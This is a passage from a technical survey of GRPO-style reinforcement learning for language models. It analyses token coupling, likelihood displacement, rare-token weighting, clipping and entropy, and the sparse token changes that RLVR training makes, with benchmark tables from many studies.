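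| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain overstates the benefit, because the ordinary run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed during training. The other two models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points. Either change could help by making the updates steadier, without any hidden credit assignment. Balancing also discards some rollouts and so changes which problems the model trains on. In another test, putting correct and wrong rollouts into separate updates substantially lowered performance. This suggests that mixing them matters, but it doesn't show whether mixing helps by improving credit assignment or by reducing noise.

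Some methods lack this cancellation. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) samples only one rollout per prompt, so it offers a filter that penalises only the most uncertain tokens in a failed rollout. *TTPO* (2026) uses GRPO's update only for wrong answers and concentrates the penalties on improbable tokens, so correct steps are usually not penalised. The negative-only training described earlier also has no rewards to offset the penalties on correct steps.

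### Correct answers that stall or lose probability

Deng and colleagues studied how coupling affects whole correct answers. They sampled eight answers per question from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question they reset the model, made one GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers. The log-likelihood barely rose for many questions and fell for some, which they call lazy likelihood displacement.

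Without the penalties on wrong answers, the likelihood of the correct ones usually rose much more, often several times as much. On the most affected questions, the wrong answers were nearly right. One question asked for the number of odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and gave eight instead of nine. Penalising that answer also penalised the words "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct answer needed.

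Their theorem measures this interference with the same two factors as before, the similarity of hidden states and the similarity of prediction errors. A correct answer gains less as its tokens' overlap with those in wrong answers grows relative to the overlap among correct answers. When they ranked questions by this score, five or six of the top ten, depending on the model, were also among the ten with the smallest measured gains for correct answers. A random ranking would have matched about two.

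To reduce the interference, they score each token in a wrong answer by its total overlap with the tokens of the correct answers. The method, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold by multiplying their advantage by 2|0.5 − p|, where p is the success rate on the question. This removes the penalty on those tokens when half the answers are correct and keeps three quarters of it when one in eight is correct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

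| Model | Before training | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

The gain is consistent in direction, but much of it comes from two small tests with one answer per problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score on a 40-problem AMC test rose from 35.0 to 47.5, while the average on the three larger benchmarks fell by 1.2 points. The likelihood measurements are stronger evidence that NTHR works as Deng and colleagues intended. NTHR raised the likelihood of correct answers more than GRPO did on every question they tested, and removing penalties from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

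The likelihood of sampled correct answers can also fall without accuracy falling. With 0/1 rewards and no division by length, the limit on flipping given above means that a small plain gradient step cannot lower the average log-likelihood of the sampled correct answers more than it lowers that of the wrong ones. If both fall, other answers gain probability, and some of those may be correct.

### A collapse in search agents

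The harm is clearest in models that use tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen models to answer factual questions with a search engine. At first the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood declined steadily while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed.

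The first action in this task is usually a search query, and a model can search well and still answer wrongly. By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong responses began with a search that returned the same documents as the search in a correct response. GRPO penalised those searches along with the wrong answers. The likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second, and the model eventually wrote nonsense instead of queries.

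A good search shared by correct and wrong responses does not explain this by itself. If every correct response and 60 per cent of the wrong ones contain it, it is still associated with success, and a simple count of the signals gives it a net increase. Deng and colleagues add a second condition, that the wrong responses have low probability and therefore large prediction errors. Suppose a correct response uses a token with probability 0.9, and a wrong one uses it with probability 0.3. With advantages of +1 and −1 and a hidden-state similarity of 0.6, the short formula gives the token in the correct response an own term of 0.01 and a coupled term of −0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.042, so the penalty from the wrong response outweighs the reward.

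The decline can then accelerate because, as the model becomes less certain, its prediction errors grow and its tokens affect each other more. The factor for two uses of a token rises from 0.0025 when both have probability 0.95 to 0.25 when both have fallen to 0.5. Search results add to the uncertainty because their text is unlike the model's own, which makes what it writes next less probable.

Deng and colleagues countered the collapse with a penalty that applies only when an action's likelihood falls, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty stabilised training. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks were 45 per cent higher than with GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37 per cent higher for a 7-billion-parameter one.

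### What decides whether coupling helps

Coupling assigns useful credit when a token appears about equally often, and with similar confidence, in correct and wrong rollouts, because the shared part of the updates then cancels and the difference remains. It does harm when the penalties on shared tokens outweigh the rewards, which can happen when an update contains too many wrong rollouts or when the model was less certain of those tokens in the wrong rollouts. Near-correct answers are the hardest case because the model should keep almost everything in them.

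Dropping the wrong answers altogether is not a good solution. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct answers only, its average score was 39.8, compared with 41.1 for GRPO. Weakening the penalty on every token in the wrong answers gave 40.0. On some questions, GRPO raised the likelihood of correct answers more than positive-only training did. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that tokens in correct answers can also contribute to the displacement, but recommends leaving them alone because they also reinforce their own answers. It favours treating the wrong answers token by token, as NTHR does.

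Shared parameters can also spread a preference from one prefix to many. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 between the hidden states of different samples in two models. When all such similarities are positive, rewarding a sampled token changes the last layer in a way that favours that token over every other token at every prefix, even where it does not fit. Tomihari suggests this is one reason training makes models more confident and their outputs less varied.

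*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which each kind of action has two equally good tokens. If every history has its own logits, the initially preferred token gains, as in the three-token example. If the histories share weights, their updates add up, and the fastest-growing outcome is for the same symbol to win in every history. A rare correct token can therefore lose probability because of what is common in other problems. But sharing also makes such a collapse easier to reverse. A small penalty for drifting from the original model can be enough, because histories where the original model strongly preferred the losing token keep pulling the shared weights back. With separate logits, that pull is exponentially small.

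### What the output-layer approximation leaves out

The two-factor formula covers only the last layer, while training changes the whole network. Cheng and colleagues compared full updates with updates to the last layer alone and found that about 70 per cent of tokens moved in the same direction under both. They consider this good support for the approximation, but chance would give about 50 per cent if rises and falls were equally common. The two kinds of update agreed much more closely in the test with omitted tokens, where uncertain uses of the same token boosted the candidate in 74 per cent of cases with last-layer updates and 75 per cent with full ones. The approximation therefore seems better at identifying strongly coupled tokens than at predicting which way a particular token will move.

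Tomihari splits the full overlap into a last-layer part and a part from the rest of the network, and argues that effective learning depends on the second. When an update changes a hidden state, it moves the logits of tokens with similar rows in the output matrix together. Words with related meanings can therefore rise or fall together, an effect the last-layer formula mostly misses. *TLPO* (2026), a method for stopping models from slipping into the wrong language, may show this effect. Updates on three tokens that lead to such slips also lowered the probability of seven others that were not in the objective. Normalisation can also lower the probability of unsampled tokens, so shared weights are not the only possible cause.

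The theorem by Deng and colleagues has a related gap, because it treats the hidden state at each prefix as a free parameter, so an update at one prefix cannot change the hidden state at another. It also assumes that all the answers begin with different tokens, and it leaves out the terms that depend on the rows of the output matrix.

Credit can also pass between tokens through attention, which a last-layer analysis can't capture. Later tokens read the hidden states of earlier ones, so the gradient from a later token flows back into the computations at earlier positions. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that this gradient carries information about which earlier computations affected the reward, and that this is why training works without a critic. If so, a model could assign credit within a single answer even if that answer shared no words with the others in its group.

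## Whether rare tokens move too much or too little

Because tokens affect each other through shared weights, those with the largest gradients can dominate the update from a whole batch. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that rare tokens do this and recommends reducing their influence. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training eliminates useful rare tokens, which it recommends protecting. Both claims can be true, because rare tokens can dominate a batch as a group even though any particular one is seldom updated.

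### Large updates that seldom happen

A sampled token's logit moves by ηA(1 − π), so each update to a rare token is large. But over 100 visits to a prefix, a token with probability 0.01 is sampled about once and its logit moves by about ηA, while a token with probability 0.9 is sampled about 90 times and its logit moves by about 9ηA in total. This total is proportional to π(1 − π), so it is largest at π = 0.5. When we include the updates from samples of other tokens, the average change in a token's logit is proportional to π, as derived earlier.

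A batch covers many prefixes, and most of its tokens are nearly certain. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sampled tokens had a probability of 0.99 and the other 100 had a probability of 0.2. With equal advantages, the gradient sizes add up to about 9 for the 900 and 80 for the 100. The less likely tokens contribute 90 per cent of the total, even though most of them are different words at different prefixes and any one of them may not appear again for many steps.

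The length of the logit update given earlier lies between η|A|(1 − π) and √2 η|A|(1 − π). Yang and colleagues extend these bounds to every layer of the network by multiplying them by the least and the most that each layer can stretch a vector. In a deep network the resulting bounds could be far apart, so we can't infer much about the early layers from them alone. Yang and colleagues also measured the gradient for all the weights in a real model and found it roughly proportional to 1 − π, which is better evidence.

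### Which tokens drive the batch

To see what this imbalance does, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with GRPO on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. They then took single steps of plain gradient descent on selected tokens. Updating only the tokens with probability below 0.25 changed probabilities across the batch in nearly the same pattern as updating all the tokens. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating only those tokens did.

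Slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 and a positive advantage became more probable. This fits the token flipping described earlier, and many of the reversals are harmless. But GRPO did much worse on the puzzles when Yang and colleagues left likely tokens out of the loss, so these tokens do matter to training.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted updates by the entropy of the position instead, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one combination of reward sign and entropy at a time. With only positive advantages, the run restricted to low-entropy positions took 5.5 times as many steps to match the high-entropy run's average accuracy on AIME 2024, and it trailed by 12 per cent at pass@32. With only negative advantages, the high-entropy run converged about 1.5 times as fast as the low-entropy run.

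These findings are compatible with Yang and colleagues' because a token's probability and a position's entropy measure different things. A token with probability 0.8 may be the most likely choice at a position where the model has real alternatives. A token with probability 0.01 may be a mistake at a position where the model strongly favoured another token. A rule based only on probability treats that mistake like any other rare token.

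### Damping rare tokens

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

1 − α + απ

With α = 0.3, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 70 per cent of its advantage and one with probability 0.9 keeps 97 per cent. The other remedy, Lopti (Low-Probability Token Isolation), updates the tokens with probability up to 0.5 first and the rest afterwards. If the first update lowers the probability of a likely token with a positive advantage, that token's gradient is larger in the second update, which can then correct the error. Updating the likely tokens first gave worse results than GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch.

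On the puzzles, reweighting improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's performance by 36 per cent relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38 per cent, and the two together by 46 per cent. The gains were largest on puzzles with many islanders. Yang and colleagues suggest that correct answers to these puzzles are scarce, so failing to reinforce their high-probability tokens does more harm. On mathematics, the two methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, and combining them did not improve it further.

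Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, reduce the influence of rare tokens in a different way. Their method, GRPO-SG, multiplies a token's probability ratio by a weight that increases with the token's logit. They justify this with a bound on generalisation error that gets smaller as the gradient does. But halving every weight would also halve the gradient, so a smaller gradient doesn't by itself show that the weights are well chosen.

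A logit is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because raising every logit equally raises the weights without changing the probabilities. GRPO-SG clips the ratio after weighting it, so a weight below the lower clipping limit removes a token's penalty, even on the first update. The method may therefore leave some rare tokens in wrong answers unpenalized while weakening the reinforcement of rare tokens in correct ones.

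GRPO-SG raised average puzzle accuracy from 0.42 to 0.63 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.75 to 0.91 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In question answering with a search tool, it raised the averages of two smaller models from 13.8 to 27.3 and from 35.2 to 40.2. When Le and colleagues reran Yang and colleagues' remedies, these again helped on the puzzles, reaching 0.52 and 0.55 on the 3-billion-parameter model, but in mathematics they changed GRPO's average by −0.2 to +0.5 points.

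Token weights have a side effect that none of these results isolate. If w_v is the weight on token v, the expected update becomes

E[Δz_v] = ηπ_v [w_v A(v) − Σ_u π_u w_u A(u)]

When tokens have different weights, a constant baseline no longer cancels out of the update. Adding c to every advantage at a prefix changes the update by ηπ_v c(w_v − w̄), where w_v is the weight on token v and w̄ is the average weight. GRPO uses one baseline for the whole prompt, so the average advantage is positive after a promising opening and negative after a poor one. Damping rare tokens therefore favours common tokens in the first case and rare tokens in the second, even if all the tokens are equally good.

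### Clipping

Training often makes several updates on one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far those updates can move the policy. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the importance ratio, a token's gradient becomes zero once its ratio rises above 1.2 if the token was rewarded, or falls below 0.8 if it was penalised.

A rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can therefore reach 0.012 before its gradient stops. A token that starts above 0.833 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. One that starts at 0.9, for example, would have to reach 1.08. Below 0.833, a rarer token needs a smaller logit increase to reach the limit. Relative to the other logits, the increase is about 0.18 for a token that starts at 0.01, 0.41 for one at 0.5, and 1.79 for one at 0.8.

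The token's probability can still rise above 0.012. One large step can overshoot the limit, and updates on other tokens can push the probability further. The limit is also recalculated from the token's current probability with each new batch. If the token reached the limit exactly in every batch, its probability would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, but a token that rare will be missing from many of them.

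DAPO raises only the upper limit. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows DAPO and sets this limit to 1.28, which lets the token reach 0.0128 and would shorten the same climb to 16 batches. Huang and colleagues say this change raises entropy. In the earlier *F-GRPO* experiments, DAPO kept more coverage than GRPO on both Qwen models but less on Llama. DAPO can differ from GRPO in other ways, so the higher limit may not fully explain these differences in coverage.

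*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the clipping limit does little for rare tokens when training makes only one update per batch, because clipping has no effect on the first update.

### Why the two limits push entropy in opposite directions

Luo and colleagues work out how one sampled token changes the entropy H of its position. For a token with probability p and advantage A, the change is

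ΔH = −ηA[p(ln p + H) − Σ_v π_v²(ln π_v + H)]

This is the entropy covariance law applied to a single sample. For the earlier four-token prefix, it gives these changes when each token earns an advantage of +1:

| Token | Probability | Entropy change per sample | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.60 | −0.139η | −0.084η |
| expand | 0.30 | +0.200η | +0.060η |
| square | 0.08 | +0.249η | +0.020η |
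| guess | 0.02 | +0.182η | +0.004η |

Rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy here, and rewarding any of the others raises it. Penalties do the opposite.

The upper limit mainly stops rewards for less likely tokens, since they reach it first. Rewarding those tokens raises entropy, so the limit lowers it, and DAPO's looser limit restores some of it. The lower limit stops penalties, and rare tokens tend to reach it first as well. A token with probability 0.01 gets there after its logit falls by 0.23 relative to the others, compared with 1.25 for a token at 0.9. Penalising rare tokens lowers entropy, so stopping those penalties keeps entropy up, and loosening the lower limit would tend to reduce it. The lower limit can also cut short a penalty on a common token, which lowers entropy, so the net effect depends on which tokens reach the limit.

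### Strengthening surprising tokens

The last column of the table adds up to zero, and Luo and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution. So if every token has the same advantage, entropy does not change on average. The higher frequency of common tokens in the samples therefore can't by itself cause the fall in entropy under GRPO, although Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to it. For entropy to fall, common tokens must also tend to have higher advantages, as the covariance law implies.

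Their remedy, STARE, adds a little weight to the rare tokens. It ranks the tokens in correct answers by surprisal, −ln π, and multiplies the advantages of the top 10 per cent by 1.1. A two-sided version also multiplies the advantages of the most surprising tokens in wrong answers by 0.9. Both act only while the batch's average entropy is below a target of 0.3, so that the extra weight doesn't make the model too random. Without this target, a multiplier of 1.01 was enough to slow the fall in entropy, and multipliers of 2 or more made entropy diverge.

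Luo and colleagues tested STARE on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, making one update per batch so that clipping had no effect. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 3.4 to 5.9 points higher than with their own GRPO baseline. In a 5,000-step run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the baseline's entropy fell almost to zero in the first 1,000 steps and its accuracy stopped improving. STARE's accuracy kept rising, and its pass@32 stayed above the baseline's throughout.

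The benefit may come more from keeping entropy up than from helping rare tokens in particular. Luo and colleagues also tried a version that left the rewards unchanged and strengthened the penalties on common tokens. On AIME 2024 it scored 39.6, compared with 37.1 for the baseline and 44.2 for the standard version.

### Telling useful rare tokens from mistakes

Rare tokens include both words that open a new line of reasoning and plain errors. Huang and colleagues call the useful ones "reasoning sparks" and give "wait", "however" and "perhaps" as examples. They found that GRPO made the model less likely to sample these words when their probability was low. An entropy bonus did not fix this. It made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common, and performance collapsed sooner.

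Their method, Lp-Reg (Low-probability Regularization), applies an extra penalty when a sampled token meets three conditions:

- its probability is among the lowest 0.5 or 1 per cent in the batch
- its probability is more than 2 per cent of the top token's probability at that position
- its advantage is negative

The method then makes a filtered copy of the distribution by setting the probability of every token below the 2 per cent threshold to zero and rescaling the rest. The penalty is the KL divergence from this copy to the policy, which measures how far the policy is from the copy. In the earlier concentrated distribution, "factor", "expand", "square" and "guess" had probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.008 and 0.002. The threshold is 0.0194, so only "factor" and "expand" remain in the copy, with probabilities of 0.980 and 0.020 after rescaling.

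This protects "expand" less than the description suggests. When the copy comes from the current policy, the divergence equals −ln Z, where Z is the total probability of the surviving tokens. Minimising it moves probability from the discarded tokens to the survivors, in proportion to the survivors' current probabilities. In the example, this raises the logit of "expand" by about 0.0002η, while a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 lowers it by 0.98η. If the copy comes from the older policy that produced the samples, the upward effect grows as the probability of "expand" falls, but it cannot exceed about 0.02η. Lp-Reg may therefore help mainly by reducing noise, or through effects on other prefixes that this calculation leaves out.

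Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for about 1,000 steps and report an average score of 60.17 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 per cent better than earlier methods. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B for 3,000 steps without a collapse, which took 81,204 GPU-hours.

Lou and colleagues study the same problem in correct answers, where GRPO also reinforces any mistakes. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in rewarded answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At each checkpoint over the first 50 updates, it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens as errors.

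Their method, TACO (Tail-Aware Credit Calibration), reduces a token's reward if it is much rarer than the model's uncertainty would suggest. The published score simplifies to a threshold on probability,

p* = 0.01·e^(−H)

and a token below it keeps a share 0.1 + 0.9p/p* of its positive advantage. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001. Where the model is nearly certain (H = 0.1), it keeps 20 per cent of its reward. Where the model is undecided (H = 2), it keeps 77 per cent. Penalties do not change.

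The next table shows how three of the methods scale a reward in the concentrated example. For reweighting, it uses α = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues chose for mathematics. Its values apply if the three less likely tokens are among STARE's top 10 per cent and entropy is below its target.

| Token | Probability | Advantage reweighting | STARE | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.10 or less | 1.00 |
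| expand | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| square | 0.008 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| guess | 0.002 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.31 |

STARE leaves "factor" at 1.00 unless it ranks among the most surprising tokens in the batch, which is unlikely because the token's probability is 0.97.

At this prefix, TACO and Lp-Reg both treat "expand" as a plausible choice and "guess" as noise. STARE and TACO can move the probability of "guess" in opposite directions, even when it is no better or worse than the other tokens. Suppose every token here led to a correct answer half the time, with advantages of +1 and −1. Ordinary training would leave the logits unchanged on average. STARE would give "guess" an average advantage of +0.05, so its probability would drift up, while TACO would give it −0.34, so its probability would drift down.

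Lou and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three times each. TACO raised average accuracy on six mathematics and two science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO with the higher clipping limit. Judging tokens by their context seems to matter. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TACO scored 31.7, compared with 29.8 for a version that used only the token's probability and 27.0 for one that reduced the same number of rewards at random. Setting the rewards of suspicious tokens to zero gave 29.1, so reducing those rewards worked better than removing them. All these scores are average accuracies, so they don't show whether TACO also removes rare correct approaches.

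### Reweighting tokens as their probabilities change

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, aim at tokens that are neither rare nor nearly certain. Their method replaces GRPO's ratio of new to old probability with

p_new(1 − p_new) / [p_old(1 − p_old)]

ReCo's ratio equals 1 on the first update of a batch, so it weights all tokens equally until their probabilities change. If a rewarded token then rises from 0.9 to 0.95, GRPO's ratio is 1.06 and ReCo's is 0.53, which halves the next update. If a token rises from 0.01 to 0.012, both ratios are about 1.2. ReCo therefore restrains common tokens but updates rare ones almost as GRPO does.

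The new ratio also loosens the lower clipping limit for common tokens. When a penalised token's probability falls from 0.9, GRPO's gradient stops at 0.72, where its ratio reaches 0.8. ReCo's ratio rises above 1 as the probability falls toward 0.5, and drops below 0.8 only once the probability reaches about 0.08.

ReCo also gives less weight to answers made up of high-probability tokens, by dividing each answer's contribution by G times the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This is a much milder correction than dividing by the probability of the whole answer. If two 500-token answers have geometric means of 0.9 and 0.8, ReCo's correction gives the second 12.5% more weight than the first, whereas dividing by the whole answer's probability would give it more than 10²⁵ times as much.

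Park and colleagues report pass@64 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 65.8 with GRPO and 68.9 with ReCo. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 46.2 with GRPO and 57.5 with ReCo, but it had scored 59.7 before either was applied. At small k, ReCo and GRPO were about equal. On the Qwen model, the token ratio alone reached 67.7 and the answer weights alone reached 68.1. DAPO scored 66.3 on the same model, and adding ReCo raised this to 67.8.

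A stronger drift penalty may explain part of the gain. With G = 8 and a mean token probability of 0.85, an answer's weight is 0.15. AdamW largely cancels this change in scale, but the drift penalty still becomes nearly seven times as strong relative to the reward. In the *F-GRPO* experiments, such a penalty alone preserved coverage.

### Comparing the remedies on equal terms

None of these studies compares all the remedies under the same conditions. The table gives results on similar 7-billion-parameter models, each compared with its own study's baseline.

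| Method | Model | Measure | Baseline | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage reweighting | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics average | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| GRPO-SG | Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, five mathematics tests | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy, six mathematics tests | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| TACO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy, six mathematics and two science tests | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| ReCo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@64, five mathematics tests | 69.0 | 72.6 |

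The baselines differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers. On AIME 2024, Luo and colleagues' baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.1, while Lou and colleagues' scored 29.9, which TACO raised only to 30.6. Luo and colleagues also copied many of the scores for competing methods from other papers. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the copied GRPO scores average 53.9 and their own baseline averages 62.5, a gap more than twice as large as STARE's gain.

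Lou and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They ran advantage reweighting and STAPO, a method that silences certain rare tokens, with the same data and training settings as TACO on three models. TACO beat reweighting by about two points on each. But they took the other two methods' own settings from the original papers without tuning them for the new conditions, and they did not test Lp-Reg, STARE, ReCo or GRPO-SG.

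Rare tokens may move too little under one training setup and too much under another, which would explain why opposite fixes can both work. STARE raised entropy in runs where the baseline's entropy had collapsed. TACO kept entropy lower and steadier in runs that already had the higher clipping limit, where the baseline's entropy fluctuated widely.

To find out whether rare tokens move too much or too little, researchers would have to train the same models on the same data, tune every method with the same budget and repeat each run several times. They would need to test both single and repeated updates per batch, since clipping and ReCo's token ratio have no effect on the first update. Runs of plain GRPO with a lower learning rate or a stronger drift penalty would show how much of each gain comes from changing the policy less. Researchers should report pass@k at large k as well as average accuracy.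 It would also help to track a fixed set of rare tokens, some useful and some mistaken, because a method that raises or lowers both kinds together does not distinguish between them.

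## How token changes add up to changes in reasoning paths

Training adjusts token probabilities, but the checker scores whole answers. Because the probability of a reasoning path is the product of its token probabilities, changes in the tokens' log-probabilities add up along the path. A few large changes can therefore make a path much more or less likely, even if the probabilities of hundreds of other tokens stay the same.

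Suppose a 500-token reasoning path includes only two real choices, each between two options, and the model picks the path's option with probability 0.3 each time. If training raises both probabilities to 0.6 and leaves those of the other 498 tokens unchanged, the path becomes four times as likely. If the second choice has the same probabilities whichever option came first, the chance of taking the other option both times falls from 0.49 to 0.16. The chance of each mixed path rises from 0.21 to 0.24, even though each includes one token that lost probability.

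If the probability of each of the other 498 tokens also rises from 0.99 to 0.995, the path becomes a further 12 times as likely. Most of that gain would come from the model settling on one wording at the expense of other wordings of the same argument. The likelihood of a particular answer therefore depends on both how often the model takes an approach and how consistently it words that approach. *F-GRPO* found that rare correct answers had become less likely, but some of that drop may have come from changes in wording alone.

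### One advantage for every step

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a correct rollout contains a mistake and a later step that fixes it, both get the same credit. Only a comparison with other rollouts can show that the earlier step was a mistake.

For example, suppose the model makes a slip at some prefix 30 per cent of the time, and that it reaches the correct answer 40 per cent of the time after the slip and 80 per cent of the time without it. The average success rate from that prefix is 68 per cent, so the slip has an average advantage of −0.28, and its logit falls on average. But in about 11 per cent of groups of eight rollouts from this prefix, the slip appears only in correct rollouts and at least one other rollout is wrong, so the update only rewards the slip.

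Larger groups make this less common. They do not help with a slip that the model always repairs, because the slip then has the same average advantage as the correct step. A reward of 0 or 1 therefore does not train the model to stop making it.

### How few positions change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions of it to find out which tokens training changes. One version was trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that restrains the policy more than DAPO does. Each trained model answered AIME 2024 problems, and the researchers compared its next-token distribution with the original model's at every position.

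The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two token distributions by averaging their KL divergences from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no token in common. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL.

These figures come from truncated distributions, which keep only the most likely tokens that together hold 70 per cent of the probability, so a token whose probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99 shows no change. However, Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the full distributions and when they used a science benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on answers from DeepSeek-R1 changed many more positions, so sparse change is not a general feature of fine-tuning.

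The average divergence was highest near the start of an answer, where the model often chooses its approach. It fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But large changes could occur anywhere, and they depended more on context than on the token itself. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions that changed a lot, yet most positions where it appeared barely changed.

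At positions with a divergence above 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the original model. The trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's most likely tokens had an original probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The cut-off of 0.1 leaves out some important changes. When one of two possible tokens rises in probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the divergence is only 0.046, but a path containing two such changes becomes four times as likely.

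### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few positions account for the gain in accuracy. In the forward test, the original model generates the answer, but the trained model supplies the token wherever the two distributions differ by more than a threshold. The reverse test switches the models' roles. The table gives results on AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed a token.

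| Writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Thirteen tokens from SimpleRL raised the original model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3 to more than 14 per cent, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7 per cent.

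Some recovery is inevitable, because with a threshold of zero the trained model would choose every token on which the two models differ, and the mixture would be identical to the trained model. The small number of swaps needed is informative because it shows that the original model can carry out most steps of a solution once the trained model has made certain choices. It doesn't measure how often the original model would make those choices unaided.

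The reverse test shows how much later steps depend on earlier ones. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable in context, but they led to different continuations, and accuracy fell to the original level.

The probability of a single path can change far more than accuracy does. If training doubled the probability of each of 38 tokens in a path, that path would become about 270 billion times as likely. SimpleRL only tripled accuracy, because the original model could already reach correct answers by many other paths.

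### Which direction a token moved

Divergence measures how much a distribution changed but not which tokens gained. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, used the signed difference for the sampled token y_t, given its prefix s_t:

Δ log p = log π_trained(y_t | s_t) − log π_original(y_t | s_t)

One experiment let the original model write and replaced a token only when training had made that token less likely by more than a set threshold. On three pairs of models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, replacing about 10 per cent of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024. Reaching the same accuracy took more replacements when positions were chosen by divergence, and more still when they were chosen by entropy.

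Besides finding the right positions, the signed rule makes the favoured token more likely than it is in the trained model. In the example where training raised that token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the rule keeps the token if the original model picks it and otherwise samples again from the trained model. The token then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, whereas replacing every token at that position would give 0.6. The signed rule may need fewer replacements partly because of this larger increase at each position.

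The same effect complicates their method for improving a trained model without more training. It exaggerates the learned change by sampling from

π_extra ∝ π_trained · (π_trained / π_original)^γ

The model samples a token normally, then redraws it from π_extra if its Δ log p is below a threshold. With γ = 0.1, redrawing 5.2 per cent of tokens raised a DAPO-trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent. In the example, redrawing with γ = 0 would raise the favoured token's probability from 0.60 to 0.84, and γ = 0.1 would add only about 0.01 more. Testing γ = 0 would show whether the exaggeration itself improves accuracy.

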